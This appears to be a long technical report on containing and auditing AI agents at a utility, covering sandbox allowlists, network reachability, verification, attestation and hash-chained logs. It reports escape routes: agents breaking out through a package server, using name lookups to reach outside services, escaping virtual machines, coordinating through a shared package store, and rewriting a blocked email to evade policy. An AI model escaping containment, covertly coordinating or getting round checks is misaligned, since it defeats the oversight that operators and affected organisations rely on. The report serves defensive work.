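After the Cowork leak, Anthropic recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that destination; it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. An entry for Anthropic's own API, for example, allows file storage with any valid customer key as well as model queries. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that passes a request only if it carries the session's own token.

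The utility is similarly exposed because its agent may contact the company that hosts the model. If that company also stores files for customers, a firewall rule that allows traffic to its address also allows uploads to other customers' accounts. The utility should restrict the connection to model queries made with the utility's own credential.

Keeping keys out of the sandbox does not by itself stop files from leaving. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows sandboxing tools closely, describes proxies that give the code a placeholder and insert the real key only on requests to the right host. This protects the utility's key, but files can still get out if the proxy also forwards requests that carry an attacker's key. The industry group CoSAI distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from authorisation, which controls what the agent may do there.

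An attacker, or the agent itself, may also take over an approved service and use its connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an allowlist therefore lets a program reach anything that a destination it can take over can reach. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out this way through a package server and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

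### A five-node example

The utility's scripts need software packages, so suppose the sandbox may contact an internal package server. The loop program stays outside the sandbox, which means that the sandbox needs no connection to the model's host. The network has five nodes: the sandbox, the package server, the internet, an update server and a control-room workstation. The firewalls allow four connections and block everything else, including connections from the internet:

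- The sandbox may contact the package server to download packages.
- The package server may contact the internet to fetch packages it does not hold.
- The update server may contact the package server to collect software updates.
- The update server may contact the workstation to install them.

The sandbox's direct reach is one node, the package server. To find its indirect reach, an engineer starts with that node, adds every node it is allowed to contact, and repeats the step for each new node until there are none left to add. The first round adds the internet and the second adds nothing, so anyone who controls the sandbox and can take over the package server can reach both the package server and the internet.

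| Connection removed | Direct reach | Indirect reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Package server | Package server, internet | None |
| Sandbox to package server | Nothing | Nothing | Scripts get no packages |
| Package server to internet | Package server | Package server | Staff must import new packages |
| Update server to package server | Package server | Package server, internet | Updates need another source |

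The utility should remove the package server's connection to the internet. Staff would keep a local copy of the packages that scripts need and check new ones before importing them. In *deepy's shortform*, a series of forum comments, deepy recommends the same for AI training environments and considers a bug in a proxy service much easier to find than a way out of both gVisor and a hypervisor. The utility must also watch how packages are imported, because an automatic download would restore the connection.

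The calculation so far counts only which nodes may open a connection to which others, but content can also flow back to the node that opened the connection. The update server collects packages from the package server, so someone who controls the package server could alter a package and wait for the update server to install it on the workstation. If the engineer includes these flows, the sandbox can affect all four of the other nodes, and it can still affect three after the internet connection is removed. The update server should have its own package source and verify the publisher's signature on every package.

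deepy also worries that agents could use a shared internal service to coordinate with one another. A package store that the sandboxes can only read would make that harder.

### How to check a boundary

The easiest check is to run a script inside the sandbox that attempts connections that should fail. For the utility, the script would try to reach a public website (by name and by numeric address), the payroll server and the host machine. As in the gateway tests, it should also attempt one permitted connection. A listener outside the sandbox should confirm that nothing arrived from the forbidden attempts, since data can leave even if no reply comes back.

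Tests of these boundaries should include name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into its address. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that used such lookups to contact an outside chatbot.

Testing whether an agent can reach the internet from inside its sandbox is easy to skip because people believe they already know the answer. Willison quotes Anthropic's report on a set of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, Claude attacked or affected real organisations. Attempting one connection from inside the sandbox before the first run would have exposed the mistake.

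A configuration comparison checks the running sandbox against the version that reviewers approved. It should cover the folders the code can access, the network rules, the account's rights and the type of isolation. A small difference can change the type of isolation. In Perot and Chen's setup, one option in the start command selects gVisor. Without it, Docker, the container software they used, would normally start an ordinary container on the host's kernel. They recognised gVisor by the distinctive messages in its kernel log. An auditor should collect such messages with a script, because an agent could make them up if asked for them.

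File boundaries need a separate test. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises resolving shortcuts before checking the path. A tester can put a shortcut in the folder that points to a harmless file outside it, then confirm that the sandbox refuses to open the file.

Reachability analysis applies the five-node calculation to a map of the whole network, built from the firewall rules and the connections each service may open. It can find unused routes that a short list of connection tests would probably miss. The result is only as accurate as the map, so engineers should compare the map with observed traffic. The map is wrong if it shows no route between two machines that communicate.

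All of these results apply only to the configuration that was tested. Green quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's Agent Security team, who describes thousands of researchers building training environments, adding tools and changing software dependencies. Any such change can invalidate the assumptions behind an environment's security. A utility changes its systems far less often, but it should still repeat the checks after every change to the tools, packages, firewall rules or sandbox software. It should also run them on a schedule because, as Anthropic notes, a tool hosted by another company can change after the customer has approved it, and the customer may not know.

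### Scoring a sandbox

georgebuilds' taxonomy, published in March 2026, would let a buyer compare sandboxes by number. It divides containment into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and observability. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the program can ignore the limit.
- 2: software enforces it, though an operator could reconfigure that software.
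- 3: the kernel enforces it, and the program cannot undo it.
- 4: the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can set the control. E2B, a hosted sandbox service, gets a strength score of 4 for compute isolation because it uses Firecracker. It gets 1 for credentials because an agent can freely read the secrets stored in its environment.

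The taxonomy also connects the layers to seven threats. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of Coder, explains the rule for data theft: the file, network and credential layers must each score at least 2. E2B scores 4, 2 and 1, so it fails on credentials. georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. Warden, a policy tool, scores 2 for credentials, so E2B and Warden together pass.

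The TechRadar article identifies two omissions. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as a kill switch or the automatic replacement of stolen credentials. The observability score measures whether logs exist and resist tampering, but not how soon a person learns of a problem. The article also says that georgebuilds inferred nearly all the scores from documentation. But the project supplies a probe for testing a running sandbox. The project's first version is still open for community review.

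The rule for data theft has a larger gap. Files leaked from Cowork through an approved destination, yet Cowork would probably have passed the rule beforehand because a virtual machine limited its file access, a software proxy limited its network access and its credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. The score also covers only the sandbox, not the services beyond it, so in the five-node example the network layer would score the same whether or not the package server could contact the internet.

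Taking the higher of two scores assumes that both products govern the same actions, which a buyer would have to test. The scores are still useful for spotting an obvious weakness, such as E2B's score of 1 for credentials, before anyone spends time on detailed checks.

### The dispute over whether sandboxing is enough

The attack on Hugging Face started an argument about whether better sandboxes would have prevented it. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quoted in July, thought even an openly available model from 2025 could have made this kind of escape with the right software around it. In his view, people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. In October, the TechRadar article likewise blamed poor construction, including missing access controls.

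Others doubt that standard products are strong enough even when configured well. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a finding by the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much to an agent skilled in cyberattacks. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* describes the test behind this finding, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, escaped from a virtual machine three times in roughly 12 hours.

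A comment under Schneier's post quotes a further result from the same research. Against Firecracker, the model froze the machine but did not escape, although the researcher thought it might have with more time. If careful configuration includes choosing a minimal virtual machine, this result partly supports those who blame configuration. But it is one failed attempt of limited length, and Anderson's warning about tiger teams applies to it. The research also tested an established isolation layer against an agent that was trying to break it, which makes Anthropic's May account less reassuring.

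Researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, wants new software and hardware that make escapes harder. One such design is Guillotine, a hypervisor for models that may study the hypervisor for weaknesses. Schneier's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025) reproduces its abstract. Mickens also says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the public lacks the details to fully verify the companies' accounts.

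Several participants have a commercial interest in the question. Coder, whose chief executive blames bad sandboxes, sells managed development environments. Edera sells isolation technology and writes that the virtual-machine finding validates an argument it has made since its founding. In contrast, the security vendor CrowdStrike reports in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that none of its own attacking agents has escaped its seven layers of controls. A buyer should ask CrowdStrike which models it used, how long the agents had, and whether they could learn from failed attempts.

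Green, who describes himself as a referee, agrees with the security specialists that the AI companies have not done containment properly, so nobody can yet tell whether the failures come from the models or from bad infrastructure.

He doesn't think fixing the infrastructure would be enough, because a useful agent needs information from outside. A sandbox can force all traffic through one gate, but there is far too much traffic for people to inspect. Another model would have to inspect it, even if the operator doesn't trust models.

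This objection applies more to a research laboratory than to the utility. A laboratory's agents may need hundreds of tools and live internet access. The utility's agent makes a few fixed queries, which an ordinary program can check without a model. The scripts are harder to inspect, which is a reason to give their sandbox as few connections as possible.

Green worries most about agents that never leave their sandboxes but obey someone who has no authority over them. During the OpenAI incident, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and the agents that read them changed their behaviour. Green expects that instructions could spread the same way through email and shared documents among agents that companies have already deployed. Stronger sandboxes would not help, because the messages travel through channels that the operator has approved.

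The utility's case notes are one of these channels, because text an attacker planted there would carry over to the next shift. The utility could narrow the channel by letting the agent reload only fixed fields, such as the computer's name and the incident's status, and keeping free text for the analysts.

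## What can mathematical proof and hardware attestation establish?

A script that tries forbidden connections tests only the attempts somebody thought of. To cover the rest, an analyst has to reason about every case at once, which is why Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system, not an AI model, and the specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A computer program usually checks each step of the proof. The proof applies only to the software described, so the utility also needs evidence that its machines run that software. Hardware attestation can supply part of that evidence.

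### Proving a rule about the quarantine service

Suppose the utility's quarantine service stores, for each request, the two approvals and whether it has disconnected the workstation. It can record an approval, record a withdrawal, or disconnect the workstation, and it disconnects only when both approvals are present. The specification requires every disconnected workstation to have both approvals on record.

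The engineer proves that the rule holds at the start and that no step can break it. It therefore holds after any number of steps, in any order. At the start nothing is disconnected, so the rule holds. Recording an approval can't break it, and neither can disconnecting, because that requires both approvals.

A withdrawal does break it. If the shift engineer withdraws approval after the disconnection, the workstation is disconnected with only one approval on record. The service worked correctly, so the mistake is in the specification, which should require both approvals at the moment of disconnection. With that change, the proof succeeds.

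The proof still concerns only the description, so code that differs from the description may break the rule. A second proof, called refinement, can show that every step of the code matches a step the description permits.

### Noninterference

A list of permitted operations is often too weak a specification for isolation, because a program can pass on information using only permitted operations. Noninterference is a stronger property, which requires that one side's actions have no effect on what the other can observe.

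Suppose two processes share a computer with 100 free blocks of memory. One handles a secret that is either 0 or 1. The other is a script that can check how much memory is free but cannot read the first process's data. If the first process takes 10 blocks when the secret is 0 and 60 when it is 1, the script gets a count of either 90 or 40 free blocks, which reveals the secret. To check for noninterference, an analyst compares two runs in which the script does the same things and only the secret differs. Here the script gets a different count in each run, so noninterference fails.

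The operator could give each process a fixed 50 blocks. The script would then read the same number in both runs. But if the processes share a cache, a small fast memory in the processor, the first process may still slow the script down measurably. A proof of noninterference therefore has to define what counts as an observation, and many such proofs leave out timing.

Most useful systems also need some information to flow. The utility wants the results of its agent's scripts to reach the loop program, but only through a component that checks their size and format. Intransitive noninterference is a version of the property that allows information to move only along stated routes. Slides from NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation, present a theorem of this kind for the C code of the seL4 kernel, but the theorem does not cover timing.

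### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*. It is so small because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs that run on top of it.

The seL4 project describes a chain of proofs. One shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. Another shows that the compiled program the processor runs matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that a correctly configured kernel prevents a program from changing data or learning other programs' information without authorisation, and from interfering with other programs' access to resources. Some versions of the kernel lack some of these proofs.

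The first proof of the C code covered 8,500 lines and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser writes that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need roughly a hundred times the work. This makes a similar proof for Linux unrealistic at present.

The project reports no functional defects in verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. This is the developers' own count, but they also report defects in the code that the proofs leave out, which makes it more credible. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main assumptions:

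- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct, as is the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The project knows this to be false, since timing is missing.

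A flaw in one of these areas can affect a verified kernel without contradicting the proof. In July, seL4 (2026) fixed one such flaw, which let a program with enough authority crash the whole system through a cache operation on some 32-bit Arm processors. Verified versions had the flaw too, because the proof assumed that cache operations were correct. The same release fixed a critical escape from a virtual machine on Intel-compatible processors, which affected only unverified versions.

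Heiser writes that the proofs apply only to a kernel running on one processor core. The project also lists multi-core operation and virtual machines on Intel-compatible processors as unverified. The proofs therefore would not cover an ordinary company server running virtual machines on many cores, even if it used seL4. They cover more on 64-bit Arm processors, where Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof, according to the forum post *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. A talk description for the 2026 seL4 Summit says the security proofs on those processors now include virtual processors. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs about concurrency and timing channels as work in progress.

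An auditor who is told that a product "runs on a formally verified kernel" should ask for the exact configuration and check whether it is on the kernel project's list of verified configurations.

### Proving a limit on an agent framework

A verified kernel can isolate an agent's process from other processes, but it has no information about which tool calls the agent is allowed to make, so the software around the AI model has to enforce those limits. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) reports a proof about this layer for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code that runs an agent as a series of connected steps. Moon and Varshney believe it is the first such proof for an agent framework.

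The proof covers a policy with three rules:

- The agent may read files only under a chosen workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may not exceed a fixed number of steps.

PocketFlow receives the model's choice as a typed action, which is a value with a fixed form, such as a request to read the file at a given path. The verified version has four kinds of action. The proof's boundary is the point where the framework turns an action into an effect.

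Moon and Varshney make no assumption about how the AI model chooses actions. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they represent the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action. They prove that for every sequence of actions of the kind the framework accepts, every effect the framework produces obeys the policy.

The guarantee therefore does not depend on the model's capability. A more capable or malicious model can choose a cleverer sequence of actions, but every action still comes from A, and the proof covers all such sequences. Similarly, any model that uses the utility's query tool can choose only from the same 2,400 requests. However, the guarantee is less useful the broader A is. If one action were "run any command", the framework could comply with its policy while the command did almost anything.

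The proof uses an abstract description of the framework, which states the permitted behaviour, and a detailed one, which follows the framework's operation. Dafny checks that both start in matching states and that every detailed step matches an abstract step with the same action. By induction, every complete detailed run matches an abstract run, so it cannot break the policy, because no abstract run does.

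### How AI models wrote the specification and the proof

An automated pipeline, itself built on PocketFlow, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification and proof. Accepting a proof from an AI model is reasonable because Dafny rejects invalid steps regardless of who wrote them. The specification is a bigger concern because a proof checker cannot verify that it expresses what people want.

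A model that reads the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does, so the pipeline hid the code while the model wrote the safety property. The pipeline then ran three checks. The first confirmed that the files were well formed. The second removed most of the proof's content and required Dafny to reject what remained, because a specification that accepts an empty proof imposes no requirements. In the third, a model inserted a plausible error into the proof, and Dafny had to reject that version too.

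Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, on a file-reading agent and on an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. They ran it with the code hidden and, for comparison, with the code visible. All four runs passed every check, but one specification was partly empty.

The model wrote the faulty specification for the document agent, with the code visible. The pipeline's template had a list of tool calls and a rule that every call on the list must be approved, but it did not mention reading documents, which was this agent's sensitive action. The model left the list empty, so the rule was trivially true and no rule covered document reads. With the code hidden, the model had treated document reads as tool calls, and the rule worked.

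Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline also needs to check that each rule applies to something in at least one possible run. To get the same evidence, an auditor can ask to see, for every rule, one action that it permits and one that it refuses.

### What lies outside the PocketFlow proof

Like any reference monitor, the verified layer controls only what passes through it. Direct Python calls, an open network connection or a flaw in the operating system could bypass it, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework in a sandbox.

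The proof also applies to the detailed description, not the running Python program. Dafny's compiler generates Python from the verified code, and a small unverified component passes the AI model's choices to that Python code. Moon and Varshney tested the resulting program with permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the cases they tested. The description also leaves out timing and concurrency (several operations running at once).

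A theorem's exact wording can also matter. The printed theorem requires each file path to start with the name of the workspace folder. A shortcut to an outside file could meet this condition, so the shortcut test for sandboxes is still worth running on a verified framework.

The policy also does not cover the content of the agent's work, such as whether a report is truthful. PocketFlow is far smaller than the frameworks most companies use, and Moon and Varshney leave larger ones such as LangChain to future work.

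### Checking access rules and firewalls exhaustively

Proofs about settings establish less but are often more practical for an operator. Access policies and firewall rules are usually simple enough for a program called a solver to analyse automatically. The solver takes the rules as logical formulas and looks for any combination of values that would violate a stated requirement. Z3, one of the tools the seL4 project uses to check compiled code, is such a solver.

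Suppose the utility's gateway has three rules for quarantine requests:

1. Allow the quarantine of an office computer if the analyst approves.
2. Allow the quarantine of a control-room workstation if the analyst and the shift engineer approve.
3. Allow the quarantine of any computer if the alert is critical and the analyst approves.

Someone added the third rule after a malware outbreak in the office. The query is whether the gateway can ever allow an agent to quarantine a control-room workstation without the engineer's approval. This fixes the target and the missing approval, which leaves four cases.

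| Analyst approved | Alert is critical | Rule that allows the request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | Refuse |
| No | Yes | None | Refuse |
| Yes | No | None | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Rule 3 | Allow |

The solver returns the last row as a counterexample. After the utility limits rule 3 to office computers, the solver proves that no counterexample exists for this set of rules.

A person can check four cases by hand, but a firewall has far more. A rule may depend on the sender's address, the receiver's address and the port number that identifies a service. The older, still common form of internet address allows 2^80 combinations of these, about 1.2 × 10^24. Testing a million per second would take about 38 billion years. A solver avoids this by reasoning about ranges of addresses that the rules treat alike. The utility could ask whether any message from the script sandbox can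 reach any control-room workstation, and get either an example of such a message or a proof that none exists.

As with reachability analysis, a proof is only as accurate as its input, so one based on last week's firewall rules may not hold if the rules have since changed. A fault in the firewall's software could also make it act differently from its rules. The solver does not check whether the facts in a request are true, so it would not detect an approval that the gateway recorded but the engineer never gave. The utility can run the analysis before each rule change takes effect, then use ordinary boundary tests to confirm that the equipment follows the rules.

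### How attestation works

Attestation is signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of which software a machine is running. One common design uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds a private key and a few registers for recording what the machine loads. If the utility wanted evidence about the server that runs its agent's loop program, the process would go like this:

1. When the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The chip combines each new hash m with the register's old value R, so that the new value is H(R, m), where H is the hash function. Software cannot set the register directly, so a malicious program that loads later cannot erase the record of its own loading.
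2. A separate verification service sends the server a fresh random number. The number stops the server from replaying a report that it made before somebody changed its software.
3. The chip signs the register values together with the random number. A certificate, usually from the manufacturer, shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verification service checks the signature and the number, then compares the register values with those of the approved software.
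5. If everything matches, the service releases the agent's credential. Otherwise the agent cannot log in to its tools.

The report also has to be tied to the connection that will receive the credential, for example by including that connection's public key. Otherwise, a compromised server could pass the challenge to a clean machine and present that machine's answer as its own.

Hardware attestation shows which software was loaded, not whether the software or the agent behaves well. An approved program with a security flaw still produces a correct report. The report is also correct when an agent is following an attacker's instructions, because a prompt injection arrives as data and doesn't change the measured files. The start-up measurements normally stay the same even if an attacker takes over a program after it has started.

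Another limit is that the basic start-up process may measure the kernel but not the agent's standing instructions or list of tools. The utility has to include those files in the measurement if it wants a change in them to block the credential. It must also update the approved values with every software patch, or the check will lock out a healthy server.

The utility's server cannot attest to the AI model, because the model runs on another company's machines. Some processors can protect a virtual machine's memory from the host and sign a report about what the virtual machine loaded. If that company offered such reports, the utility could check more of the system. Otherwise, it has to take the company's word for which model answers its requests.

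### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Two preprints from November 2026 apply the word "attestation" to agents, but neither uses hardware to produce the evidence. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) addresses requests between agents in different organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and decides which other organisations to trust. Before an agent runs, software compares its AI model, selected tools and standing instructions, which its certificate alone would not reveal, with approved versions. Other checks cover identity, individual tool calls and record-keeping.

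Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation with 14 attacks. They planned 75 trials per attack, running each of five wordings three times on each of five AI models. With no ATI checks, the system stopped 43% of attempts, mostly because the model refused. With all the blocking checks on, it stopped 84%. These totals include some figures that Nguyen and Husain inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks that they ran in every configuration, the share of attempts stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

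The comparison with approved versions had the clearest effect:

| Attack | Stopped with no ATI checks | Stopped with all blocking checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the AI model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 79% | 100% |
| Changing the standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection in data | 51% | 52% |

The first three results are weaker evidence than they appear. The simulated attack changes a value and the check tests for changed values, so detection is almost guaranteed. The check also runs in the same process as the agent and accepts the values it finds there, so an attacker who controlled the machine could report the approved values while running something else. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and have not built the hardware-based version. They have released a separate package that uses signed reports, but the results do not come from it, and it also relies on the host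 to report accurately.

The prompt injection result fits the general limit of attestation. The evaluation has other weaknesses. A panel of five AI models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also among the models tested. Rates for attacks that no check targeted still varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between configurations, so small differences in the results mean little.

A rule against processing the same transaction twice stopped only 75% of attempts, because it searched for the transaction's number in text that the agent wrote, and some models left the number out. A tool that required the number in a separate field would not have this problem, which is a practical reason to use typed actions, as Moon and Varshney do.

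### Behavioural attestation on shared supercomputers

The other preprint concerns high-performance computing, where many research groups share a cluster of powerful machines. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions hidden in a shared file or a tool's output. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile of the files, network destinations, tools and data volumes that its task requires. A program in each machine's kernel monitors the agent's system calls. Once a second, a collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and can have the cluster's job scheduler slow, suspend or end the agent's job.

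They call this "behavioural attestation", but it is closer to live monitoring with signed evidence, because it reports what the agent did rather than which software the machine loaded. It can therefore detect some effects of a prompt injection that a start-up measurement would miss.

On one machine, AEGIS detected all four attacks the researchers built, in three trials each. The median delay was about half a second, because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting interval. By then, a median of 50 to 519 bytes had left, depending on the attack. That is too little to hold much research data, but 50 bytes is enough for a password. Shortening the interval to a tenth of a second cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds but used more processor time.

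Li, Niu and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a controlled test program. Removing any one of four specialised checks, such as the limit on data volume, let one of the four attacks through. On their own, rules about file paths caught none of the attacks. An operator who installs only part of the system should not expect it to catch as many attacks as the full system.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows totaling 42 actions. That sample is small, so even if false alarms occurred independently on 7% of actions, the test would still have had about a 5% chance of producing none. An agent that performs thousands of actions a day could trigger many false alarms at a rate this test might have missed.

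AEGIS also misses any harmful action that the profile permits, so a person has to review profiles, especially since an AI model can generate them from a task description. AEGIS assumes that the machine's kernel, the collector and the job scheduler have not been compromised. Hardware attestation could partly support this assumption by showing that the machine loaded the approved kernel and collector before the agent's job began, but it would not detect an attacker who took over the kernel later.

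## How can an auditor trust the record of what an agent did?

Hardware attestation can show that the utility's server started with approved software, but it does not record what the agent did afterwards. Suppose a reviewer asks a month later why workstation 14 went offline one night. She needs records detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, who authorised it and what happened, and good reasons to believe those records.

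### What an entry must contain

A log line that reads "quarantine tool called, success" would leave most of her questions open. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate two measures that are easy to confuse: whether an action appears in the log at all, and whether enough of its details survive to reconstruct it. For the quarantine request at 02:10, a sufficient entry might look like this:

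| Field | Value | Component that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | Q-0917 | Gateway |
| Time | Requested 02:10:07, approved 02:12:31 and 02:13:02, disconnected 02:13:05 | Gateway, policy engine, quarantine service |
| Agent | Alert agent, loop program version 3.2, hashes of its standing instructions and tool list | Gateway |
| Model | Name and version that the hosting company returned | Proxy on the connection to the model |
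| Acting for | The analyst who started the agent at the beginning of the shift | Authorisation server |
| Input sources | Alert 5512 and two query results, each with a hash of its text | Proxy on the connection to the model |
| Tool and arguments | Quarantine request, workstation 14 | Gateway |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 2 of policy version 41; the duty analyst and the shift engineer approved workstation 14 | Policy engine |
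| Result | Workstation 14 disconnected | Quarantine service |

The request number links records from several components. If the agent had passed work to a sub-agent, the entry would also need to include the delegation chain.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar set of fields, but with separate entries for the action the model proposed and the command that ran. If the model proposed disconnecting workstation 14 and the service disconnected workstation 15, the fault lies in the software between them.

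One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that software can evaluate. If the policy engine recorded two approvals but not the workstation they applied to, nobody could later tell whether the utility had followed its two-person rule. Even a log that follows a standard can have this gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a draft on agent identity from the internet standards body IETF. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

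The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets approval to send the new version. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor cannot see that the agent may have been trying to get around the policy.

Fixed fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and looked for the policy check that had evaluated the harmful command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup by field returned only the correct entry.

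### Why the agent should not keep its own log

In most agents, the loop program (also called a harness) writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the log. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

An attacker who takes over such an agent can rewrite its log, but a log can also be wrong without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The logs looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the agent.

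The utility should therefore collect its audit records from components that the agent must use but cannot control. The gateway, policy engine, authorisation server and quarantine service each send entries to a log service on a separate machine. A proxy between the loop program and the model's host also sends the log service the text they exchange. The log service accepts new entries and has no command for changing old ones.

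The agent's credential should give it no access to the log service. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends placing agents where they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete audit records. The staff who administer the agent should not also administer the log service, because one person could then change both the agent and its logs.

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to ensure that agents log their actions in a tamper-proof way. The findings on harnesses suggest asking instead which component other than the agent should log those actions. The loop program's own log is still worth keeping to compare with that component's log.

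### How a hash chain exposes a change

The log service itself could be altered, by an intruder or by an administrator with something to hide. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. Each entry m(i) is stored with a hash that also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || m(i))

H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

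A toy hash function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. In this example, the entries are the ID numbers of four quarantined computers, the starting value is 1, and someone later changes the second entry from 27 to 28.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
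| 1 | 14 | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| 2 | 27 | 74 | 28 | 75 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 8 | 33 |
| 4 | 33 | 15 | 33 | 64 |

If the intruder changes only the entry, a verifier computes 75 where the log holds 74. If the intruder corrects that hash too, the mismatch moves to the third entry. To hide the change, the intruder has to recompute every later hash, which changes the final one from 15 to 64. The rewritten chain is consistent, so only someone who had noted the original final hash could detect the change. Anyone could find a different entry that gives the same hash with this toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with a real hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes.

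An entry must always be encoded as the same bytes, or a harmless difference in formatting will look like tampering. The authorisation system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which keeps its log on a separate machine, also puts a running number into each hash so that a verifier can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

The chain is weakest at its end, because if an intruder deletes the last entry, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain alone exposed every change except the edit and the deletion at the last entry. Nguyen and Husain found the same gap in the log of their Agent Trust Infrastructure, even though every entry there is also signed.

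Signatures show which key produced an entry, and Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their integrity scale. But whoever holds the key can also sign an altered log, so a signature doesn't protect a regulator against a utility that holds the key.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the organisation, called a witness. In the toy example, a witness who held the number 15 would expose both the rewritten chain and the deleted last entry.

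To check a single entry in a chain, the verifier has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree reduces this work. The log service hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The witness needs only this last hash, called the root.

Suppose the log has eight entries and the utility wants to prove that the third is among them. It gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the witness's root. If they match, the entry was in the log when the witness received the root.

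Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so a proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes. A similar proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's, with nothing removed.

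Linked hashes and Merkle logs are well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies both to complete agent sessions. According to the paper, linked hashes began as a way to timestamp documents, and Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use, runs Merkle logs at the scale of the whole internet.

The witness can be an auditor, a commercial timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on whom to trust. They estimate that it would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, based on measured transaction sizes and assumed prices. A utility and its regulator can usually agree in advance on whom to trust, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler in such cases.

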